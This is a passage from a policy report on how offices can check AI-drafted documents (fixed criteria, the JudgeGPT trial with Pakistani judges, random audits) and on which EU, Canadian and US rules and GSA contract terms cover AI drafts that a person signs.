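Running the same request several times is not a substitute for the official's own judgment, because it does not reliably reduce a model's biases. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) tested this on biases such as anchoring and a preference for the status quo. Asking several different models can also create pressure to conform. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) treats advice from multiple AI systems as a trade-off between accuracy and that pressure. If three models agree, an official may hesitate to disagree, even though models often share errors.

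### Fixing the criteria first

DOGE asked ChatGPT which National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) grants related to DEI but didn't define the term. An office can avoid this by writing down its definitions, cutoffs and weights before anyone runs the model. This also stops people from adjusting the criteria until a favored option wins.

Suppose a model scores two bids on price, quality and delivery. Bidder A gets 9, 6 and 7, and Bidder B gets 6, 9 and 8. If the weights are 50%, 30% and 20%, A wins by 7.7 to 7.3. If they are 40%, 40% and 20%, B wins by 7.6 to 7.4. Both sets of weights are defensible, so an official who chooses them after seeing the scores is in effect choosing the winner.

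Fixed criteria require the office to settle its disagreements earlier. If the files contain something nobody foresaw, the office can change the criteria, as long as it records the reason and reruns every case. Fixed criteria don't correct biased scores. The criteria can also be biased from the start, like the tailored requirements in Bellingham, so someone other than the person requesting the purchase should approve them.

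### Training judges in Pakistan

Training can change what people ask a model to do. For *Courts of Tomorrow* (2026), Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash worked with Pakistan's judiciary to build JudgeGPT, an assistant that combines OpenAI's GPT-4 models with about 129,000 rulings and statutes. Of 1,559 trial judges, they randomly assigned 1,197 to get the assistant and a course on using it, 180 to get the assistant and a general course on law and technology, and 182 to get only the general course. The JudgeGPT course, which had six 90-minute evening lectures and practical assignments, taught judges to verify citations and warned them about open-ended legal questions.

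Judges who took this course used the assistant more for improving and summarizing text, and less for open-ended questions. The researchers also classified requests by how much of the decision the judge had handed over. Nearly 60% of requests were for information. In about a fifth, the judge had already reached a conclusion and wanted help writing it up. In another fifth, the judge asked for more substantial help, such as assessing the right decision or producing the reasoning. The course seems to have led judges to use the assistant more for writing up their own conclusions and less for making decisions.

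That shift is in the share of requests, and the trained judges made many more requests. They sent about 212 each, compared with 25 from judges who had the assistant but took only the general course. The trained judges sent nearly all the requests, so the overall figure of one fifth should roughly apply to them, which comes to about 42 substantial handovers per judge. That is more than the 25 requests of any kind that the other judges each sent. The course therefore probably increased the number of substantial handovers, even though they became a smaller share of requests.

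Mehmood and colleagues found no clear sign of harm. They estimate that a district with the median share of trained judges resolved about 1,848 more cases a year, an increase of 6.3%, and appeals per case did not rise. They also found little change in gender or religious bias in the language of the opinions. These measures might miss a subtler slant. The judges had also volunteered, so others might use the assistant less carefully.

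### Source links and random checks

JudgeGPT's answers have footnotes that open the passages behind them. An office can require the same kind of footnotes in AI-written summaries, so that a reviewer who doubts the $4 million figure can open the page it came from. Every judge with the assistant had these footnotes, so the trial can't show how much they helped.

Links make it easier to catch invented or distorted claims, but only if someone opens them. If two of a summary's 20 claims are wrong, a reviewer who checks five at random has about a 45% chance of finding at least one of them. It is better to start with the claims that the decision depends on. Links also don't help reviewers find omissions, because a missing sentence has no link. To notice that the summary omits the drainage condition, someone has to list the conditions in the consultant's report and look for each one in the summary.

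Since nobody can do this for every file, an office can pick a random sample, including cases the tool screened out, and have a colleague review each one in full from the original documents. An office with 1,000 drafts a year might review 50, which would take 150 hours at three hours each. If the colleague finds no serious faults, the true rate of serious faults could still be as high as about 6% (3/50, a standard approximation for 95% confidence). The office should also review cases where the official's first judgment differed widely from the draft. It still needs the random sample, because the official and the tool may have made the same mistake.

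### When a light check is enough

These procedures would be a waste of time for most routine drafts. Suppose one draft in 100 contains a serious error, and an hour's check costs $50 and catches half of those errors. If the error would cost $2,000, the check prevents only $10 in losses on average, which is less than it costs. If the error would cost $400,000, the check prevents $2,000 in losses on average.

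A quick read is usually enough for a reformatted table or a meeting invitation, where mistakes are easy to see and correct. It isn't always enough for familiar work, since wrong suggestions misled the Los Angeles caseworkers even on easy questions. A better criterion is whether the reviewer can check the draft against a reliable source in a minute or two, as when comparing a fuel price with the contract. Education's share of the budget can't be checked this way, so even a short draft about it needs more than a quick read.

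Experts may already divide their attention this way. In Fogliato and colleagues' experiment, seeing the AI tool's marks first had little influence on radiologists' findings that were critical for the animal's health, and much more on their other findings. The researchers suggest that the radiologists put more effort into the critical ones. Officials may likewise put more effort into large budget lines, which would leave the many small ones most exposed to a slant that repeats in every draft. The random sample should therefore include some small items.

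## Laws and purchasing rules that apply to AI drafts

Offices can mostly choose whether to adopt the procedures in the previous section. Laws on automated decisions protect people when a machine makes a decision about them, but an office that uses AI drafts can argue that its official made the decision and the machine only prepared the file. That argument fails if the law counts preparing a decision as making it, and the rules in Europe, Canada and the United States differ on when it does.

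### A credit score that counted as a decision

The leading European case began when a lender turned down a German woman, known in the court papers as OQ. The lender had received negative information about her from SCHUFA, a company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. She asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held on her and to erase some of it. SCHUFA told her her score and outlined its method, but refused to disclose the factors and their weights, citing trade secrecy. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

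Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that significantly affect a person. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a credit score is itself a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse loans in almost all cases.

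The judges also considered what would happen if the score counted only as preparation. SCHUFA could explain the score but would not have to, because it had decided nothing. The bank might have to explain its decision but generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, so OQ would have had nobody to ask about the calculation.

The ruling means that a company may produce such a score only if the score is necessary for a contract, a law authorizes it or the person has explicitly consented. The person then has the right to demand human intervention, contest the result and get meaningful information about the logic involved.

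If an employer almost never interviews anyone outside the shortlist a vendor's tool produces, a job applicant left off that list is in much the same position as OQ. The ruling fits less well when an employer runs its own chatbot, because the argument about the missing explanation concerned three separate parties. It probably also fits less well when a manager rewrites much of a drafted appraisal.

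The result rested on a factual finding about what banks did with the scores (Verfassungsblog, 2023). An employer's legal position could therefore depend on how often its recruiters overrule the tool. If they reinstate two of every 200 applicants it rejects, the tool seems decisive, but if they reinstate 60, that is much harder to argue. How often people agree with a tool can overstate how much they rely on it, as the Dane County trial showed.

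Article 22 protects only individuals. It doesn't help a library that loses part of its budget or a company that loses a tender.

### What the EU's AI Act treats as preparation

The EU's AI Act regulates systems according to their intended purpose, so its duties don't depend on how much a particular official relied on a draft. Its list of high-risk uses includes recruiting people, deciding on promotion or dismissal, and evaluating employees' performance, but not drafting budgets. Tools for evaluating tenders are generally not high-risk, even when a bidder is self-employed, unless they in effect select the person instead of the proposal.

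The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) still treat a system as high-risk when a human signs the final decision. In employment, the Commission counts a system as making decisions even when a person formally decides but "significantly relies" on its output.

The Act exempts systems that perform only a preparatory task, but the Commission interprets this exemption narrowly. A tool that shows an official the relevant legal provisions may qualify, but one that produces a specific recommendation or evaluation of the case does not. Tools that profile people, for instance by using personal data to assess their performance at work, do not qualify either. Other exemptions cover narrow procedural tasks, improvements to work a person has already finished, and checks for patterns in past decisions. The table applies these rules to personnel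 documents.

| Document | Probably exempt | Probably high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Job description | The tool writes up tasks and qualifications that a recruiter has chosen | The tool chooses the required qualifications |
| Job applications | The tool puts résumé data into a searchable database | The tool scores, ranks or shortlists applicants |
| Appraisal | The tool polishes a finished text without changing its conclusion | The tool evaluates the employee |
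| Past hiring decisions | The tool looks for inconsistencies in anonymized records | The tool also evaluates the recruiters personally |

A tool like Citi's that writes first drafts of performance appraisals would probably be high-risk under the EU AI Act if a bank used it in the EU, because it does more than polish a judgment the manager has already made. The Act places no high-risk duties on a tool that writes purchasing specifications, although a specification can exclude bidders just as required qualifications exclude job applicants.

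A vendor can't avoid the rules by splitting a shortlisting tool into a summarizer and a scorer, because the European Commission would assess them together. General-purpose chatbots are harder to classify. If the provider presents its chatbot as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as intended. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the marketing suggests otherwise. An employer that turns an ordinary chatbot into a shortlisting tool may take on the provider's duties.

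These guidelines are a nonbinding draft from May 2026, and only the Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026).

### Duties that start in 2027 or later

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee and override them. These people must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, particularly when the system makes recommendations for human decisions. Employers must assign competent people to oversee the system, keep its logs for at least six months and inform workers before using it. Anyone significantly affected by the resulting decision can ask the employer to explain the system's role, but the right to an explanation does not include a right to have the decision reversed.

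Awareness is a modest goal, since warnings did not protect the essay writers from slanted autocomplete. The Act doesn't require employers to have officials record their own judgment before seeing a draft.

These duties don't apply to employment systems yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but amendments that took effect in July moved the date to December 2, 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). One reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, since updated).

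Systems on the market before December 2027 are covered only if someone substantially modifies them afterward, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even without such changes. A city that starts using a new shortlisting tool in November 2027 could have more than two and a half years before the duties apply. It isn't clear whether replacing the language model inside the tool would count as a substantial modification, although that could alter every draft.

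The amendments make some testing easier by extending the legal basis for using sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias. Orrick notes that this use must be strictly necessary and that the change doesn't require anyone to look for bias.

### Canada's rule for tools that assist

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making defines an automated decision system as technology that "assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers." A recommendation that a federal official reviews and signs can therefore be covered, largely regardless of how strongly the official relied on it.

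Before using such a system, a department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that assigns the system to one of four levels, and publish the results. At the two highest levels, a person must make the final decision. The department must also explain decisions to the people affected and tell them how to challenge the result. In 2023 the government extended the directive to internal services, which include personnel work.

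The directive binds federal departments, not firms or cities. It covers only administrative decisions that affect someone's rights, privileges or interests, so an AI-drafted budget line would usually fall outside it. Under a broad definition of assistance, a department may have to fill in the questionnaire for a tool that has little effect on its decisions.

### "Principal basis" and other American tests

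The US budget office's 2025 memo on AI use sets the narrower "principal basis" standard described earlier. Before using a system that meets this standard, an agency must test it and assess its impact. The agency must also provide human oversight and, where appropriate, an appeal. The wording resembles the European court's "draws strongly," but each agency decides for itself whether its system meets the standard. The memo is also guidance rather than law, and it gives applicants no general right to sue.

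The test is also hard to apply to a series of drafts. Suppose a model summarizes an employee's file, a second model drafts an appraisal from the summary, and a manager recommends dismissal after reading both. An agency could plausibly deny that either document was the principal basis, even if the manager would have decided differently without them. The EU's draft guidelines handle this better because they consider the combined system.

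State and city rules have mostly covered employment. New York City's law on automated employment tools requires an annual bias audit and advance notice to candidates when a tool "substantially" assists or replaces human discretion. Under the city's rules, a score meets this test if an employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives the score 40% of the weight, an interview 35% and a work sample 25% is covered. If the employer instead gives the score 35% and the interview 40%, it can fall outside the law.

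California's employment regulations, which took effect in October 2025, apply to systems that make decisions or help people make them, even if the system's output isn't decisive. Employers must keep the related data for four years. A rejected applicant can use the state's existing procedures to challenge discrimination. An Illinois law in effect since January 2026 requires employers to tell workers when they use AI in decisions such as hiring and promotion. Neither state's rules give applicants a way to challenge a slant unrelated to discrimination, such as a preference for people who worked at famous companies.

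### What a buyer can demand from the supplier

A purchasing contract can cover AI drafts whatever role the drafts play in a decision. The budget office's other 2025 memo tells agencies how to buy AI and directs them to share what they learn, such as useful contract terms on testing. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) reviewed 13 purchases at four agencies and found that none of the four was systematically collecting these lessons. GAO also found that suppliers sometimes introduced AI capabilities when an agency had set no specific requirements for AI. An agency could therefore receive a drafting feature before deciding how to check it.

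The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs many of the government's purchasing programs, has since issued standard contract terms for language models, which took effect on October 19, 2026. The terms cover chatbots and AI-enabled document tools, but not tools that contractors use only internally (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). GSA introduced the terms as a "class deviation" from its existing regulations, which let it use them before a formal rulemaking that is still to come.

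Suppliers must use "reasonable efforts" to make a model prioritize accuracy and objectivity and acknowledge uncertainty. The government may run automated tests for bias and other problems and may suspend the model at any time. A supplier has seven days to report a material change that materially increases bias or makes the answers less truthful. It must report a material violation of the terms within 72 hours, the law firm Wiley explains in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

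The terms override conflicting conditions in a supplier's own agreements, so an agency could presumably run a counterfactual test even if the supplier's usual terms restrict benchmarking. This is an advantage over buying the same chatbot on consumer terms. But the duty to report changes depends on what counts as material, and a supplier might not notice a lean as small as the one in the 100-city example, or might consider it too small to report.

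GSA's June draft referred to "unbiased AI principles" and would have prohibited suppliers from embedding partisan or ideological judgments in a model. Technology companies objected to parts of the draft, including those principles (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The final terms omit most of this language, but the government can still test for "unsolicited ideological content." Agencies must therefore decide which leanings count as ideological, and they may be slower to look for ones they like.

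The contract gives rights to the agency, not to the people affected by the agency's decisions. A losing bidder can't use these terms to demand a test of the tool that summarized its bid, although it may still be able to file an ordinary bid protest. GSA's terms also don't require the official who receives a draft to read the original documents.

### Disclosing AI use in rulemaking

Official documents usually show who signed them but not whether AI drafted them. *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (Newhouse, 2026) reports increasing concern that AI could make US agencies' decisions harder to explain and defend as the Trump administration pursues deregulation. Agencies normally have to publish a proposed rule, consider the public's comments and give reasons for the final version. If a model summarizes the comments and leaves out an important objection, officials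 may be unable to show they considered it.

The case for disclosure is strongest when a model has chosen options, produced figures or summarized evidence. An outsider who had the prompt and the summary could compare what the public wrote with what officials read. But an agency is responsible for its rule no matter who drafted it, and it has generally never had to name the employee or consultant who wrote the first version. Readers would also learn very little from a label on every document that passed through a grammar checker.

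A lawsuit won't necessarily reveal the prompt. Courts usually review a rule on the record the agency compiled, which often leaves out internal drafts. In the humanities grants case, the plaintiffs obtained the ChatGPT exchange as evidence, but challengers to an ordinary regulation may not be able to obtain similar evidence. The National Archives advises that AI use does not automatically create a federal record, which makes it less certain that a prompt will still exist when someone asks for it.

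The label "AI-assisted" could apply to both a corrected comma and the Kingsland ordinances, so a useful disclosure would name the model and state what it produced. The office would also keep the prompt and the original draft.

### Which drafts the rules reach

The table compares the main rules. It leaves out the general laws on discrimination, public records and purchasing that may also apply.

| Rule | Does it cover a draft that a person signs? | Who keeps records? | Who can challenge the result? |
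|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR after the SCHUFA ruling | If it concerns an individual and proves decisive in practice | The organization responsible for the data, which must be able to show compliance | The person affected, through a data protection authority or court |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Yes, for most evaluations of applicants and employees | The provider and the employer | The person affected can request an explanation and complain to a regulator |
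| Canada's directive | Yes, for federal administrative decisions | The department | The person affected, through existing appeals |
| US memo on AI use | If the draft is the principal basis for a significant decision | The agency | The person affected, if the agency offers an appeal |
| New York City's law | If a score or recommendation carries enough weight in hiring or promotion | The employer, which publishes a summary of the audit | The city enforces it, and candidates can complain |
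| California's employment regulations | Yes, if the system facilitates an employment decision | The employer, for four years | A person who alleges discrimination |
| GSA's contract terms | Yes, if the government bought the tool under these terms | The contractor documents its compliance | The agency, as the customer |

These rules protect people least from AI-drafted budgets. Several of them let a person contest a rejected job application, but none gives library users a right to contest an AI-drafted figure that led a council to cut the library's funding. Those users have to rely on the council's public debate, and the people debating may not know that the cut came from an AI draft.

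### The case against heavier duties

Applying the strictest duties to every AI draft would take a lot of staff time. Suppose a department produces 6,000 drafts a year and a law requires a 15-minute written review of each. The reviews would take 1,500 hours a year, most of a full-time job. If 5,400 of the drafts are routine letters and reformatted tables, the department would spend 1,350 of those hours reviewing the drafts where mistakes matter least.

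In August 2026 PSC (2026), a trade association for government contractors, asked GSA to phase in its terms and reduce the compliance burden. It also objected to duties that contractors would have to pass on to the developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download. A contractor may have no agreement with such a developer, and so no way to impose terms on it. The final terms limit these duties to subcontractors that handle government data. Some people who had commented on the drafts welcomed the final terms but still worried about how they would work in practice, according to *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026).

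A rule can harm the people it is meant to protect if it delays a useful tool. The Los Angeles caseworkers did much better with a highly accurate chatbot than on their own. If an office had to complete a year of paperwork before introducing such a tool, people who need food benefits would get worse advice in the meantime. The EU's postponement also suggests that legislators can set duties faster than anyone can work out how to meet them.

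The most serious objection to mandatory review is that it can become a formality. A reviewer with 40 files to clear by the end of the day can tick a box or paste the same sentence into each one. If the law requires written reasons, the reviewer can ask the model to write them. The file would then look more carefully reviewed, and the reviewer's signature might make it harder for an applicant to argue that a machine had made the decision. Even visible edits don't prove that a review worked, as the experiment with patient messages showed.

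These objections apply less to a duty to keep records. Once software saves the prompt, the draft and the final text automatically, keeping them takes little staff time, and staff need to examine only a random sample and the records of decisions that someone challenges. The records would contain personal data and confidential bids, so an office would have to restrict access and set a date for deleting them. If it deletes them before the deadline for an appeal, an applicant who appeals after that date won't be able to use them.
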